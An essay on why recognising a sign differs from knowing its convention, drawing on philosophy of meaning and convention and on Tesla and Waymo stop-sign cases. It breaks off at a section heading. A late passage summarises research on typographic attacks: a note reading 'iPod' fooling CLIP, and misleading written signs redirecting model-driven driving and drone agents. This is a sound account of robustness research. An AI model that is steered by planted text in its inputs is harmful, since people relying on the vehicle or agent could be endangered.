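# Recognising a sign and knowing its convention: what image classifiers miss and what follows for machines that must act

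## Signs, conventions and what an image classifier learns

A sign is anything visible that people take to carry a meaning, such as a road sign, a traffic light, a raised hand, a uniform or a pair of chopsticks laid across a bowl. Some signs have their meaning because of physics or biology, as when dark clouds mean rain, but most road signs, gestures and uniforms mean what they do by convention. A convention is a regularity of behaviour that people keep to because they expect others to, where another regularity would have served as well.

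Software has been able to find signs in pictures for decades, and it works very well for common road signs in daylight. For much of that time the standard tool was the image classifier, a model that assigns an image one label from a fixed list. A driver who sees a sign also knows what it requires, of whom, and when something else takes precedence, and very little of this shows on the sign itself. Lacking this knowledge did little harm while software only sorted photographs, but it matters more now that driverless cars carry passengers on public streets.

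### How a classifier learns its labels

Training starts with a large set of images, each of which people have given one label from a list of K labels. ImageNet, the collection that dominated the field in the 2010s, has about 1.28 million training images and 1,000 labels in its usual form.

The model itself is a function with millions of adjustable numbers, its weights. It takes the pixels of an image and returns one score per label, z_1 to z_K. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

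p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

A measure of error, the cross-entropy loss, compares these probabilities with the labels that people gave. For N images, with x_i the i-th image and y_i its label, it is

L = −(1/N) × Σ_i log p(y_i | x_i)

The loss is small when the model gives the right label a high probability, and it grows quickly as that probability falls. For example, if the four labels are stop sign, speed limit sign, traffic light and none of these, and the model's scores for an image are 4, 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.83, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.02. The loss is −log 0.83, or about 0.19, if the image shows a stop sign, and about 2.19 if it shows a speed limit sign. Training changes all the weights slightly in whatever direction lowers the loss, and repeats this for batch after batch of images.

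This calculation uses only each label's position on the list, number 1 or number 2, and not its wording. If somebody renamed "stop sign" to "go sign" throughout the training set, the same training run would produce exactly the same weights. If a country decided that drivers should speed up at red octagons, the classifier would still recognise red octagons as well as before, because the loss has no term for what drivers do.

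An image classifier can learn a good deal about a sign's surroundings, such as poles and junctions, because they help predict the label. It can also sort pictures into categories that exist only by convention. For example, "bridegroom" is one of ImageNet's thousand labels, and a model can learn to recognise bridegrooms by their suits, their flowers and the person in white beside them without any information about what marriage commits anyone to. An engineer could also replace the object labels with duties, such as "must stop" and "may proceed", and training would then target something closer to the convention. But the same scene can oblige one road user to stop and leave another free to proceed, and a single label per picture can't represent both.

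The classifier outputs K probabilities, one for each label, and the surrounding software usually picks the label with the largest. The probabilities add up to one even when the picture fits none of the labels. Other software, or a person, decides what a vehicle should do about the chosen label.

### Models that train on captions, and models that answer

CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021, has no fixed list of labels. Its developers gathered about 400 million images from the internet, together with the text that accompanied them. One network turns each image into a string of numbers, and another turns each text into a string of the same length. Training moves the two strings closer together if the image and text came as a pair, and further apart if they did not. The loss is still cross-entropy, but the captions in each batch replace the label list. In a batch of N pairs, the model learns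 to match each image to its own text among the N texts, and each text to its own image among the N images. After training, a user can write any set of candidate descriptions, and CLIP ranks them by how closely they fit a given picture.

A model can learn some conventions from captions, since people mention what things are for and what people do about them. How much it learns depends on what people write, and hardly anyone captions a photograph of a junction by saying that the law requires the cars to wait.

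A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text together and answers in text. The usual design feeds the output of an image network into a large language model, which produces its answer one word-piece at a time. Training minimises cross-entropy once more, now over the next word-piece w_t, given the image and everything before it:

L = −Σ_t log p(w_t | image, w_1, …, w_(t−1))

The language model in a VLM has usually been pretrained on an enormous amount of text, including many discussions of the rules of the road. A VLM can therefore often state the rule that goes with a sign, which a classifier cannot do. It may still apply the rule incorrectly to the scene in front of the camera, and there may be nothing that acts on its answer.

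People have long disputed whether a system that has only read about a convention understands it. In *Machines of Meaning*, Nunes and Antunes (2024) define a symbol as the rendering of a social norm, with no meaning in itself, and "meaning" as the link between the symbol and the behaviour it elicits. They note that smoke is a sign of fire, but puffs of smoke in an agreed pattern are a symbol, which somebody has to learn. On their view, a machine properly acquires such a symbol only by experiencing the situations in which its use is relevant, guided by goals. They cite the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who earlier likened a system with nothing but text to a person trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. A model with cameras is somewhat better off. For practical purposes, it is enough to test whether the system gave the right answer about the convention and whether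 the machine then did the right thing, though this cruder test leaves the dispute open.

### A man lifts his hat

In *Meaning in the Visual Arts*, the art historian Erwin Panofsky analyses an everyday greeting in layers that separate seeing from knowing better than most later technical vocabulary does. An acquaintance on the street lifts his hat. As pure form, this is a change in a pattern of colours, lines and volumes. An onlooker who identifies the pattern as a man and the change as the lifting of a hat has grasped what Panofsky calls the factual meaning. The onlooker may also sense good humour or hostility from the manner of the gesture, and Panofsky calls this the expressional meaning. Both need only practical familiarity with objects and events, so he groups them as primary or natural meanings.

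The gesture's meaning as a greeting belongs to another layer, the secondary or conventional one. To recognise that meaning, the onlooker has to know the customs of a particular civilisation. An ancient Greek would see the man, the hat and the movement but could not tell that the gesture was polite.

The conventional layer depends on the factual one, but not the reverse. In Panofsky's example, painters identify Saint Bartholomew by a knife, so if the object is actually a corkscrew, the figure is not Saint Bartholomew. Recognising the knife is not enough to identify him, because the viewer must also know the convention. An ordinary object classifier works at the factual layer, so its accuracy, however high, is evidence about that layer only.

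Panofsky thought that the custom of taking off a hat in greeting came from armed men who took off their helmets to show peaceful intentions. *On the Construction and Sources of Erwin Panofsky's Iconology* (Konečný, 2021) shows that Panofsky very probably took this from the literary historian Karl Borinski, who asked in 1908 who still thinks of the helmet when taking off a hat. Presumably almost nobody did, and people went on greeting each other without difficulty. Someone can know a convention, in the sense of knowing what to do and what to expect of others, without knowing its history, so a machine needs to know less than it might seem.

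### Spots and bell rings

The philosopher Paul Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, drew a related distinction between two senses of the verb "to mean". Certain spots mean measles in the sense he called natural. If the patient turns out not to have measles, then the spots did not mean measles. Three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full in the sense he called non-natural, and they still mean this if the conductor has made a mistake and the bus is half empty. The conductor also meant something by the rings, or should have, whereas nobody meant anything by the spots. The distinction matters for anything that has to act on signs, because a non-natural sign can be clearly visible and undamaged while what it conveys is untrue.

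Grice argued that the bell's meaning is more than an association that passengers have learned. Many people put on a tail coat when they are about to go to a dance, and others who see the coat conclude that there is a dance, but putting it on does not mean "I am going to a dance" in the way that the bell means "the bus is full". This distinction poses a problem for machine learning, because a model that trains on which things occur together will learn the coat and the bell in the same way.

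Grice proposed that a person means something by a gesture or an utterance when they intend it to produce an effect in an audience through the audience's recognition of that intention. In his example, one policeman stops a car by standing in its way and another by waving. The first relies on the driver not wanting to hit anyone, and obstacle-avoidance software can respond to him as it would to a fallen tree. The wave works only if the driver recognises what the policeman wants. Grice also required that this recognition give the audience a reason to act, not merely cause a reaction.

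Grice was willing to say that a traffic light's change to red meant that the traffic was to stop, but he found it very unnatural to say that somebody, such as the city corporation, meant this by it. He settled for "some sort of reference to somebody's intentions". He also warned that his distinction was not the familiar one between natural and conventional signs, because an improvised gesture can be understood and so mean something non-naturally without resting on any convention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* describes his later programme as explaining the standing, conventional meaning of sentences through what speakers mean on particular occasions. Conventional meaning is therefore narrower than non-natural meaning. It is what people are to do or believe on seeing a sign because of a convention, and not because of the sign's physical causes.

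### Two drivers on a narrow road

David Lewis's *Convention* (1969), which still sets the terms of the discussion, examines what a convention is. One of its opening examples is driving on winding two-lane roads, where it matters little to each driver whether they keep left or right, provided the others do the same.

With two drivers who meet head-on, the problem fits in a small table. Each cell gives the first driver's payoff and then the second's.

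| | Second keeps left | Second keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **First keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **First keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Two of the four cells are equilibria, combinations in which neither driver could have done better by changing side alone. Nothing in the table favours one over the other. Suppose the first driver thinks the second will keep left with probability p. Keeping left then has an expected payoff of p and keeping right has one of 1 − p, so the first driver should keep left if p is above one half. The best choice depends entirely on what the first driver expects the second to do, which a photograph of an unmarked, empty road does not show.

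Lewis's definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives in full, generalises this. Keeping left is a convention among a population of drivers if five things hold:

1. Everyone keeps left.
2. Everyone expects everyone else to keep left.
3. Everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions.
4. Everyone prefers that all keep left, on condition that at least all but one do.
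5. Everyone would prefer that all keep right, on condition that at least all but one did that instead.

These facts must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. Lewis later allowed for exceptions, since real drivers do not always conform. The fifth condition captures the arbitrariness of the convention. W. V. Quine said more simply in his foreword to the book that, for all anyone cares, the red light could have meant "go".

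Modelling traffic lights takes a slightly richer game, because each driver at a crossing would rather go first, though both prefer any agreed order to a collision or a standstill. Let going first be worth 2, going second 1 and a failure to agree 0. If the drivers choose independently, in the only symmetric equilibrium each insists on going first with probability 2/3 and expects a payoff of 2/3. If they both follow a device that picks one of them at random to go first, each expects 3/2. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a proposal to treat conventions in general as correlated equilibria, with drivers who follow a traffic signal as an example. On this reading, a red light is half of an arrangement, and the other half, the green light facing the cross street, is usually out of view.

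Lewis also described signalling games. *Convention for One*, a paper of August 2026, sets out the simplest version. A sender observes which of two states the world is in and sends one of two signals. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses one of two acts. Both get 1 if the act fits the state and 0 otherwise. Either signal can stand for either state, so there are two equally good codes. In each code, the receiver has a rule for which act to choose given each signal. A classifier identifies which signal has arrived but has no rule for choosing an act.

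The same paper argues, against most of the literature, that one person can have a convention with herself. Its example is Kate, who takes a pill in the night but cannot remember in the morning whether she did, so she starts tipping over the medicine bottle to signal that she has taken it. Whether this counts as a convention is debatable, and the paper concedes that some of its cases are borderline, but the example clearly illustrates the difference between recognising a sign and knowing its convention. Given an image from a camera in Kate's bedroom, a perfect classifier would report a bottle on its side. Inferring that she has taken the pill also requires knowing her code, which she could have set up the other way round.

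### What counts as what

Lewis explains why people keep to a regularity. The philosopher John Searle was more interested in how a physical thing comes to have a status that its physical properties do not explain. *Coupling purposes with status-functions in artificial institutions* (Cunha, Hübner and de Brito, 2021) gives his formula as "X counts as Y in C". For example, a piece of paper (X) counts as money (Y) in a bank (C), and a certain arrangement of pieces counts as checkmate in a game of chess. Rules of this form are called counts-as rules, and programmers have built formal versions of them.

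All three terms matter in the formula "X counts as Y in context C". An image classifier identifies X, but context is the most common reason a conventional sign doesn't have the status its picture suggests. A banknote in a film, for example, is still a rectangle of printed paper, but it can't buy anything.

Y can also go wrong. Cunha and colleagues noticed this outside computer vision, in systems of interacting programs that use counts-as rules to give shared meanings to each other's actions. In most such systems, they argue, Y is only a label, and nothing records what the status is *for*. They imagine a program, Bob, whose goal is to have a book and whose instructions tie that goal to "payment". Bob succeeds in a bookshop but gets stuck in a library, which has books but no payments, because nothing connects the status of payment with the purpose of getting a book. The example is invented,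 but it describes fairly well any system that has the right name for a sign and no account of its function.

### What people do and what they ought to do

A driver on an ordinary road does not want to be the only one on the wrong side, so the convention needs little enforcement. With many other rules, a person can gain by breaking them while others comply, as when someone jumps a queue. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri developed an account of social norms for such cases in *The Grammar of Society* (2006). In her account, people prefer to follow a norm on condition that they expect enough others to follow it (an empirical expectation) and believe that enough others think they ought to follow it and may punish them if they do not (a normative expectation). A person who stops believing that anyone else queues, or that anyone minds if he doesn't, may well stop queueing, even if what he sees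 in front of the counter has not changed.

A social norm is a rule of behaviour that members of a group expect one another to follow, and they disapprove of or punish those who break it. The line between norms and conventions is not sharp. Lewis argued that conventions tend to become norms, because a person who breaks one acts against the known preferences of others and can expect reproach. Margaret Gilbert replied that a tendency is not enough, since rational agents could keep up a convention in Lewis's sense without regarding it as a norm. She also described the opposite case, a social circle whose members are supposed to send thank-you notes after a dinner party but hardly ever do. Under Lewis's definition this circle has no such convention, though most people would say it has one and neglects it.

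The thank-you notes show why what is normal (people do it) has to stay separate from what is normative (people ought to do it). Olson and Forbus (2022), in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, built this separation into a program that learns norms from English sentences. For each behaviour in a context, the program keeps one entry for how prevalent the behaviour is, on a scale from "never" to "continuously", and another for whether it is obligatory, optional or impermissible. "People never eat on the bus" fills the first entry, and "You should not eat on the bus" fills the second. Neither entry determines the other. Cheating, for example, is common, but few would call it permissible.

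Someone who only watches others can see what they do but has to infer whether it is forbidden, optional or required. Olson and Forbus give the example of a child on a first visit to a restaurant where another child throws peanut shells on the floor and nobody objects. The visitor can rule out that this is forbidden, but should leave open whether it is optional or required until better evidence turns up. This difficulty did not arise for their program because its teachers stated the norms outright, but it does arise for models that learn from pictures or recorded driving. A record of what drivers do shows how often they exceed the speed limit, and a model trained only to predict their behaviour will learn to reproduce the speeding without marking it as a violation.

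### Five questions

A person or machine that acts on a sign has to answer five questions, if only implicitly. One such sign is a temporary "no stopping" notice that a city has tied to a lamp post before a street fair.

1. *Is the sign there?* The driver has to notice the notice and recognise it as one. This is the classifier's question.
2. *What does it mean?* Drivers may not stop here, even to let a passenger out. The answer comes from the convention and not from the cardboard.
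3. *Does it bind me here and now?* The notice may exempt residents, or cover only one side of the street. This is the C in Searle's formula.
4. *What does it override, and what overrides it?* It suspends the permanent parking sign on the same post, and it gives way to a police officer who orders the driver to pull over.
5. *How long does it hold?* Until the fair is over, perhaps, even if the notice hangs there for another week.

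A system that answers the first question correctly can still get any of the other four wrong, even if its cameras work perfectly. It can also answer all five correctly in words and then act differently. Each of the seven cases below shows which of the questions the system got wrong, starting with a plainly visible sign that nobody has to obey.

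## The stop sign on a billboard

In April 2021 Andy Weedman posted that his Tesla Model 3, driving on Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, "kept slamming on the brakes" on a stretch of road with no stop sign. After a few trips he found the cause, a billboard reminding drivers to stop for school buses, with a large picture of a stop sign. Futurism's *Tesla Keeps “Slamming on the Brakes” When It Sees Stop Sign* describes his follow-up video, in which the car goes from 35 miles per hour to a standstill in the middle of the road.

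Tesla had released its "Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control" a year earlier. According to Business Insider, the feature was still in beta and owners had to switch it on themselves. Even for a beta feature, the mistake is odd. The octagon was tens of feet above the roadway, as KnowTechie noted, and next to it was a police officer who, if real, would have been about 20 feet tall. Jalopnik's *This Billboard That Confuses Tesla Autopilot Is A Good Reminder* gave the car credit for detecting a stop sign on an unlit billboard at all, but remarked that almost no human would take it for a real one.

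The car got the first two of the five questions more or less right. An octagon with the correct colours and lettering was in view, and such an octagon means that drivers must stop. The car got the third question wrong, which is whether the sign binds anyone here and now. In the formula "X counts as Y in context C", the software had X and Y right but C wrong. The billboard's designers meant something by the octagon, but they were mentioning the stop sign, not using it, much as a dictionary entry for "fire" is not a warning to leave the building.

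The car arguably got the first question wrong, because a picture of a stop sign isn't a stop sign. A better sensor might have noticed that the octagon was part of a much larger flat panel. But the same kind of mistake happens with real objects. In AI Incident Database's *Incident 533*, a Tesla was on a highway behind a truck hauling unlit traffic lights, and the car's software took them for a constant trail of traffic lights along the road. Sharper vision would not have helped, because they were real traffic lights.

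In 2020 a Tesla stopped for a Burger King logo, according to OECD's *Tesla Autopilot Mistakes Burger King Logo for Stop Sign* (2020). Unlike the billboard error, this was a plain failure of perception. A logo isn't a stop sign in any context, and more training pictures of the logo could fix the error. Stickers that make a classifier misread a genuine stop sign also cause a failure of perception. The billboard error is harder to fix with more training pictures, because the software found what its developers had trained it to find. The error also wasn't limited to one location, since Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2021) deliberately stopped a Tesla with a stop sign inside an advertisement on a digital billboard.

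Tesla could presumably have trained the car to ignore stop signs on billboards. But Jalopnik pointed out that from some angles a real stop sign appears to be part of a billboard behind it, and a car that ignored it might drive into cross traffic. The article suggested putting a machine-readable code on genuine signs. This would expose counterfeits, but a code that only certified the sign would still be valid if the sign were in the back of a truck. To rule out that case, the code would have to include the sign's location, so it would effectively serve as a map.

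### Signs that bind some drivers, or only at times

Tesla's engineers knew about this kind of problem before Weedman's post. Andrej Karpathy, who then led the company's AI work, spent part of a 2020 conference talk on stop signs, and Roboflow (2020) sorts his examples into four groups. Two of them, signs half hidden behind other objects and signs on unusual mountings, are problems of perception. The other two are "exceptions", which do not require every driver to stop, and "conditional" signs, which apply only some of the time, such as one on a swinging gate or one held by a road worker.

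Some American stop signs have a small plate underneath that reads "except right turn". A driver turning right may carry on, but any other driver who sees the same sign has to stop.

Tesla's method for detecting half-hidden stop signs shows why the exceptions are harder. *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign* reports that engineers noticed the boxes the software drew around such signs were flickering. They trained a model to detect partly hidden stop signs and sent it to customers' cars to collect similar images. The cars returned tens of thousands of examples, which the engineers used to improve the main system. The method works for signs hidden by foliage because a person can label the image "stop sign" and the label is correct for every driver. For an exception, somebody also has to record the plate's wording, and other software has to compare it with the car's route.

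Tesla, at least, no longer works this way. When Elon Musk demonstrated version 12 of Full Self-Driving (FSD), the company's more ambitious driver-assistance system, in August 2023, he said that it had no line of code for stopping at stop signs, as InsideEVs reported. It had learned from videos of people driving. EVANNEX's *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Test Drives FSD v12 in Livestream* quotes his colleague Ashok Elluswamy as saying that version 11 had over 300,000 lines of C++ and that basically none of it remained. Tesla made the change for city driving first and for highways only at the end of September 2024, according to Fortune (2025). Elluswamy (2026), in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, describes a single "end-to-end" network that uses only cameras and no detailed maps.

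Such a system takes in camera images and puts out driving commands. The network does not have to label something a stop sign and then class it as binding or not. If the training videos contain enough drivers who turned right past an "except right turn" plate without stopping, the network can learn the exception. But if it then makes a mistake, there may be no separate record of whether it missed the plate, misread it or gave it too little weight. Elluswamy has said that Tesla used to prefer separate modules because they were "so much easier to debug", according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. According to the same article, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has moved in the same direction, and people who think it still relies on handwritten rules are at least exaggerating.

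### Judging a sign by where it stands

*Stop sign detection and response*, a Waymo patent (Silver, Ferguson and colleagues, 2018), clearly illustrates the older approach. It separates detecting a stop sign from deciding whether the sign applies to the vehicle. The car carries a detailed map that includes the stop signs its makers know about. When the software finds an octagon, it compares the location with the map and checks whether the size and angle match how a sign at that spot should look from the car's position.

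If everything matches, the software treats the sign as permanent and checks the map to see whether it applies to the car's lane or the cross street. The map can also make the car stop where its sensors have found no sign, which would help when a hedge hides one.

If the map has no sign there, the software uses clues in the scene, including the sign's height and size, its distance from the road and from the lanes, whether it is upright, and whether a person is next to it. A small upright sign in the road, raised above a certain height and close to a person, is probably a crossing guard's or a construction worker's. An upside-down sign probably belongs to a worker who is not holding it up at the moment.

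The fifth question is how long to wait, which depends on the type of sign. At a junction, the car follows the usual laws and practices. At a crosswalk, it waits until no pedestrians are within some distance. For a handheld sign, it waits until the sign is out of the road and far enough from its edge.

The patent ties its thresholds to the expectations of human drivers. A driver is unlikely to notice a small sign held low and several metres from the road, and would probably not stop even after noticing it. In effect, the engineers use a sign's position as a proxy for what other people will expect, and in Lewis's account conventions depend on those expectations. The proxy is sensible because road authorities put signs in predictable places so that drivers know which ones are meant for them.

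It is still only a stand-in, though. Read literally, the patent's first claim describes two tests, whether an octagon is higher than one threshold and whether it is larger than another, and Weedman's billboard would pass both. Only the additional checks, such as the map and the distance from the edge of the road, could rule it out. Size can also mislead when a sign does bind the driver. Autoblog (2022) reported that Teslas were stopping too early on certain highway exit ramps, where the stop signs were a foot and a half taller than ordinary ones. The cars presumably mistook large signs for near ones.

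Anguelov, Waymo's principal scientist, gives a better counterexample in his lecture *Taming the Long Tail of Autonomous Driving Challenges*. One of Waymo's cars had filmed a cyclist carrying a stop sign. Anguelov didn't know where the man had picked it up, but the car certainly didn't need to stop for it. The sign was genuine, close to a person and on the road, so it met several of the patent's conditions for a handheld sign, but the cyclist had no role that entitled him to stop traffic.

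Movement helps in some of these cases. Tesla North's *Video Shows How Tesla Autopilot Handles a Moving Stop Sign* (2020) describes a clip in which a Tesla followed a vehicle with a stop sign on its rear and distinguished the sign from a real one. But a crossing guard's sign moves too, and drivers have to obey it.

### A stop sign on a T-shirt

In May 2024 (OECD, *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona*, 2024), the Arizona video maker Jason Carr informally tested this. He put on a T-shirt with a picture of a stop sign and stepped out from behind parked cars in front of Waymo's driverless taxis, which stopped. Commenters objected that the cars had probably stopped for a pedestrian who seemed about to walk into the road, so Carr ran four more tests from the sidewalk. According to the journalist Jordan Mulach, the cars stopped in three of them. They drove on when he walked away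 or hid the shirt.

The results were less consistent at night, Carscoops reported, perhaps because a T-shirt reflects less light than a road sign. Carr suspected that the software misidentified him as a construction worker with a handheld sign, and Carscoops found this very reasonable. Waymo did not immediately comment.

There were only four trials, and there is no mention in the reports of a comparison with a man in a plain shirt in the same spots. The best evidence that the cars were reacting to the picture is that they moved off when he hid it. Carr's explanation also fits the patent, since his octagon was small, upright, near the edge of the road and directly on a person's body.

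Whether the cars behaved badly is less clear. Let p be the probability that an octagon really binds the car, M the cost of driving past it if it does, and F the cost of stopping for nothing. Stopping is the better choice if

p × M > (1 − p) × F, which is the same as p > F / (F + M)

If driving past a real road worker is 99 times as bad as a pointless stop, the car should stop whenever p, the probability that the sign is in force, is above 1%. On a quiet street F is a few seconds' delay, so stopping for Carr did little harm. On Weedman's road, F included the chance that the driver behind would not brake in time, so a car equally unsure about an octagon should have been more cautious about stopping. A classifier's confidence score can't be used as p, because it measures how much the thing looks like a stop sign.

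### The same sign across borders

Part of the stop sign's convention is arbitrary, as its national variants show. Quebec's octagons read "ARRÊT", Brazil's "PARE" and Mexico's "ALTO", while Israel's show a raised hand and no word. Japan uses a red triangle that points downwards. In the United States, stop signs were usually yellow until 1954. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Signs and Signals, an international treaty, allows either the red octagon or a circle with a triangle inside it.

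For a classifier, these variants are a problem of perception, and pictures from more countries will solve it. Signs that look the same but carry different rules are a harder problem. Under the Vienna Convention, a driver at an octagonal stop sign stops and then gives way to traffic on the road ahead. At the all-way stops common in North America, every approach has an octagon, and drivers generally leave in the order they arrived. Signs there often carry an "all way" plate, but without one, a close-up of the octagon does not show which rule applies.

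### Two societies, one training run

Suppose two societies have identical red octagons, which mean "stop" in society A and "butcher's shop" in society B. Each society collects close-up photographs of its signs and gives them numbered labels, and the two sets of images and labels happen to be identical. An engineer trains the same classifier on each collection.

The classifier's expected loss, for weights w, is

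R(w) = E[−log p_w(y | x)]

where the average runs over pairs of an image x and a label y. The pairs have the same distribution in both societies, so R_A(w) = R_B(w) for every setting of the weights. The slope of the loss, which tells the training procedure how to change the weights, is therefore the same too. If both runs start from the same weights and take the images in the same order, they will produce identical networks. More data would not help, and neither would a larger network.

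The argument does not depend on this particular loss. Let D be the whole collection of images and labels. Since D is equally probable in either society, Bayes' rule gives

P(A | D) / P(B | D) = P(A) / P(B)

An ideal reasoner who started with no idea which society had supplied the data would still have no idea after studying it. Any beliefs the reasoner has about stopping and butchers must come from somewhere else.

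A real data set comes close to this thought experiment. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) has more than 50,000 images in 43 classes. Each image shows one sign with a narrow margin around it, and the label is a number from 0 to 42. The stop sign is number 14. In a 2011 competition using this benchmark, the best neural networks labelled 99.46% of the test images correctly, compared with an average of 98.84% for people. Unlike the networks, those people presumably knew what a German driver has to do at most of the signs, but the test could not measure that knowledge.

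In practice, the two collections would never match, because even a narrow margin shows a little background, and behind a butcher's sign that would more often be a shopfront than a tree. This suggests that the argument depends heavily on how tightly the pictures are cropped.

### What street scenes add

Uncropped street photographs differ between the two societies. In A, cars queue at octagons near junctions, while in B, octagons hang over shop windows and the traffic goes past. If, for illustration, the car nearest an octagon is standing still 60% of the time in A and 15% of the time in B, each standing car multiplies the odds in favour of A by 0.60/0.15, or 4, and each moving car multiplies them by 0.40/0.85, or about 0.47. Five standing cars and no moving ones would raise even odds to 1,024 to 1, if the observations were independent. A still photograph often leaves it unclear whether a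 car is moving, but a few seconds of video will usually show it.

So images can contain evidence of a convention, and the two-societies argument applies only to data from which somebody has removed it. But a classifier may not use this evidence. If its task is still to detect an octagon, a clearly visible octagon is enough, and the standing cars don't help lower the loss. They are useful only when the octagon is hard to see, and the classifier may then learn that a queue of cars makes an octagon more likely. To drive, it would need to use the octagon to predict what the cars will do.

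Training a model to predict the next few seconds of a video, or when the driver will brake, does reward it for learning that relation. Such a model might also respond correctly to Weedman's billboard, because human drivers pass billboards of this kind without slowing down. But these billboards are much rarer than real stop signs, so there are few examples of the case the car got wrong. People also don't always do what a sign requires. In the 2023 demonstration of version 12, the car itself failed to come to a full stop at a stop sign, as EVANNEX noted.

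### What makes something a stop sign detector?

*Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2021) asks what the output of a neural network is about. One of its examples is an imaginary program called StopSignDetector, which takes images from a car's camera and blinks a red light if there is a stop sign ahead. A programmer then decides that the light should announce giraffes instead, but doesn't change the code. It would be strange to conclude that the program has become a very bad giraffe detector. The programmer's intention alone therefore doesn't determine what the light means.

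A sceptic can reply that the light doesn't have to mean anything. StopSignDetector reliably blinks at stop signs, so a blink is a good enough reason to believe that a stop sign is ahead. Cappelen and Dever call this view No-Content-Just-Evidence, and many engineers would probably be content with it.

Cappelen and Dever doubt that the sceptic is justified in saying "reliably". The network trains on two piles of pictures, one with stop signs and one without. It learns to respond to an enormously complicated property of images, which Cappelen and Dever call S. Most pictures in the first pile have S and most in the second lack it. But many different properties could divide the same two piles, and two networks trained on the same data do disagree about some new pictures. The training results alone give no reason to think that S and stop signs will occur together in other pictures. The book's main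 evidence is that small changes to an image can leave it with one but not the other.

The billboard is a more ordinary case in which recognising a stop sign differs from knowing whether it is in force. Nobody tampered with the image, and a person would also say that it shows a stop sign. The detector was right if its job was to recognise anything that looks like a stop sign, but wrong if its job was to find stop signs in force. Its training pictures could not establish which job it had learned if everything in them that looked like a stop sign was also in force.

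This part of the argument seems too strong to me. Even mere users of such systems can test a detector on new roads, as companies do, and gather evidence of reliability that the training piles did not provide. Cappelen and Dever admit that their case against the sceptic is not conclusive. They conjecture that a satisfactory theory of reliability would be very close to a theory of content anyway.

Their own proposal is externalist: the content of an output depends on things outside the network, such as its training history, and cannot be found by inspecting the weights. An externalist can accept everything in the two-societies argument and still deny that the two networks are about the same thing. One network's label 14 would be about stop signs and the other's about butchers' signs, because the two societies' cameras recorded different things. This position is coherent, but it gives a passenger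 little reassurance, because swapping the two networks would not change how either car behaves.

### The parrot that says "red"

Robert Brandom sets a different standard in *Making It Explicit* (1994) and later work. He imagines a parrot that reliably squawks "that's red" in the presence of red things. A person may make the same noise on the same occasions, but according to Brandom, only the person is applying a concept, because the person can use the remark in reasoning. The person can infer that a scarlet thing is red, and that a red thing is coloured and not green. The parrot draws none of these conclusions. Iron also responds reliably to its surroundings, by rusting when wet, but few people would credit it with the concept of wetness.

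Brandom takes the idea from Wilfrid Sellars. In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), Sellars describes an assistant in a tie shop that has just had electric light installed. The assistant offers a neighbour a tie that he calls green. The neighbour says it isn't green and takes him outside, where it is plainly blue. The assistant gradually learns to say that a tie looks green in the shop but is blue. Sellars concludes that even a simple colour report depends on knowing the conditions in which how a thing looks is a good guide to how it is. An Autopilot with that kind of knowledge about octagons might have treated the billboard as something that only looks like a stop sign.

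By this standard, an image classifier can label stop signs accurately and still lack the concept of a stop sign. Someone who has the concept can infer that the car in front will probably brake, that the cross street may have no sign, and that a stop sign pictured in an advertisement doesn't require anyone to stop.

Making inference the test faces serious objections. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore argued in *Holism* (1992) that if a concept is defined by its inferences, people who draw different inferences have different concepts. A learner who has never heard of all-way stops would then lack her instructor's concept, which seems wrong. Brandom can answer that people communicate by keeping track of each other's commitments and don't need identical concepts, but he still has to explain which inferences matter most. Others object that infants and animals appear to have concepts even though they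 can't give reasons. Brandom largely accepts that his view denies them concepts, and he reserves the word "concept" for creatures that can give reasons.

Vision-language models also complicate the argument, because they can usually state the inferences about stop signs in words and so are no longer parrots in the original sense. But Brandom also requires a speaker to take responsibility for what it asserts, and philosophers will keep disagreeing about whether a machine can do that. For a car, Sellars's distinction between moves from perception into language, moves within language, and moves from language into action is more useful. A classifier makes the first kind, and a model that discusses a photograph makes the second as well. Weedman's car needed all three, including a correct decision not to brake.

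### Captions and the pull of written words

Captions can distinguish the two societies. People in B would write "the butcher on our corner" under some of their photographs, and people in A would write "waiting at the stop sign". A model such as CLIP, which learns to match images with text, would have a different loss in each society and end up with different weights.

Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, found single units in CLIP that respond to a subject in several forms. The best known responds to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider" and drawings of the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Such a unit links a picture to words and ideas that people associate with it, and CLIP can learn something about conventions through these links. Nothing in training on cropped road signs would lead a classifier to form a unit like this.

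An association is still much less than a rule, as Grice's tail coat shows. The same study found that CLIP could confuse a written word with the thing it names. CLIP identified a photographed Granny Smith apple with a probability of 85.6%. When the researchers stuck a paper note reading "iPod" on the apple, CLIP gave "iPod" 99.7% and the apple 0.1%. A person who reads the note still knows that the object is an apple. CLIP had learned that the word and the object tend to go with the same captions, and nothing in its training required it to tell which was in the picture.

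Later models have inherited some of this weakness. *SCAM* (Westerhoff et al., 2025) tested vision-language models on 1,162 photographs of objects with misleading words nearby, and the words reduced accuracy even in models that could hold a conversation about the picture. The paper traced the weakness to the image networks inside these models and found that larger language models made it less severe. The systems tested are now several generations old, so the size of the effect today may be quite different. *CHAI* (Burbano et al., 2025) tested actions rather than labels, and found that misleading written signs could redirect model-driven agents in driving and drone tasks, and a real robotic vehicle.

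A car can't solve the problem by ignoring all writing. A plate that reads "except right turn" is supposed to change what the stop sign above it requires, and a driver who ignores it will annoy the drivers behind. But a handwritten note with the same words on the same post should change nothing. Both texts may be equally legible, so a model that can read them also needs information about who is entitled to put words on a road sign.

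## Judging everyday behaviour in pictures from sixteen countries

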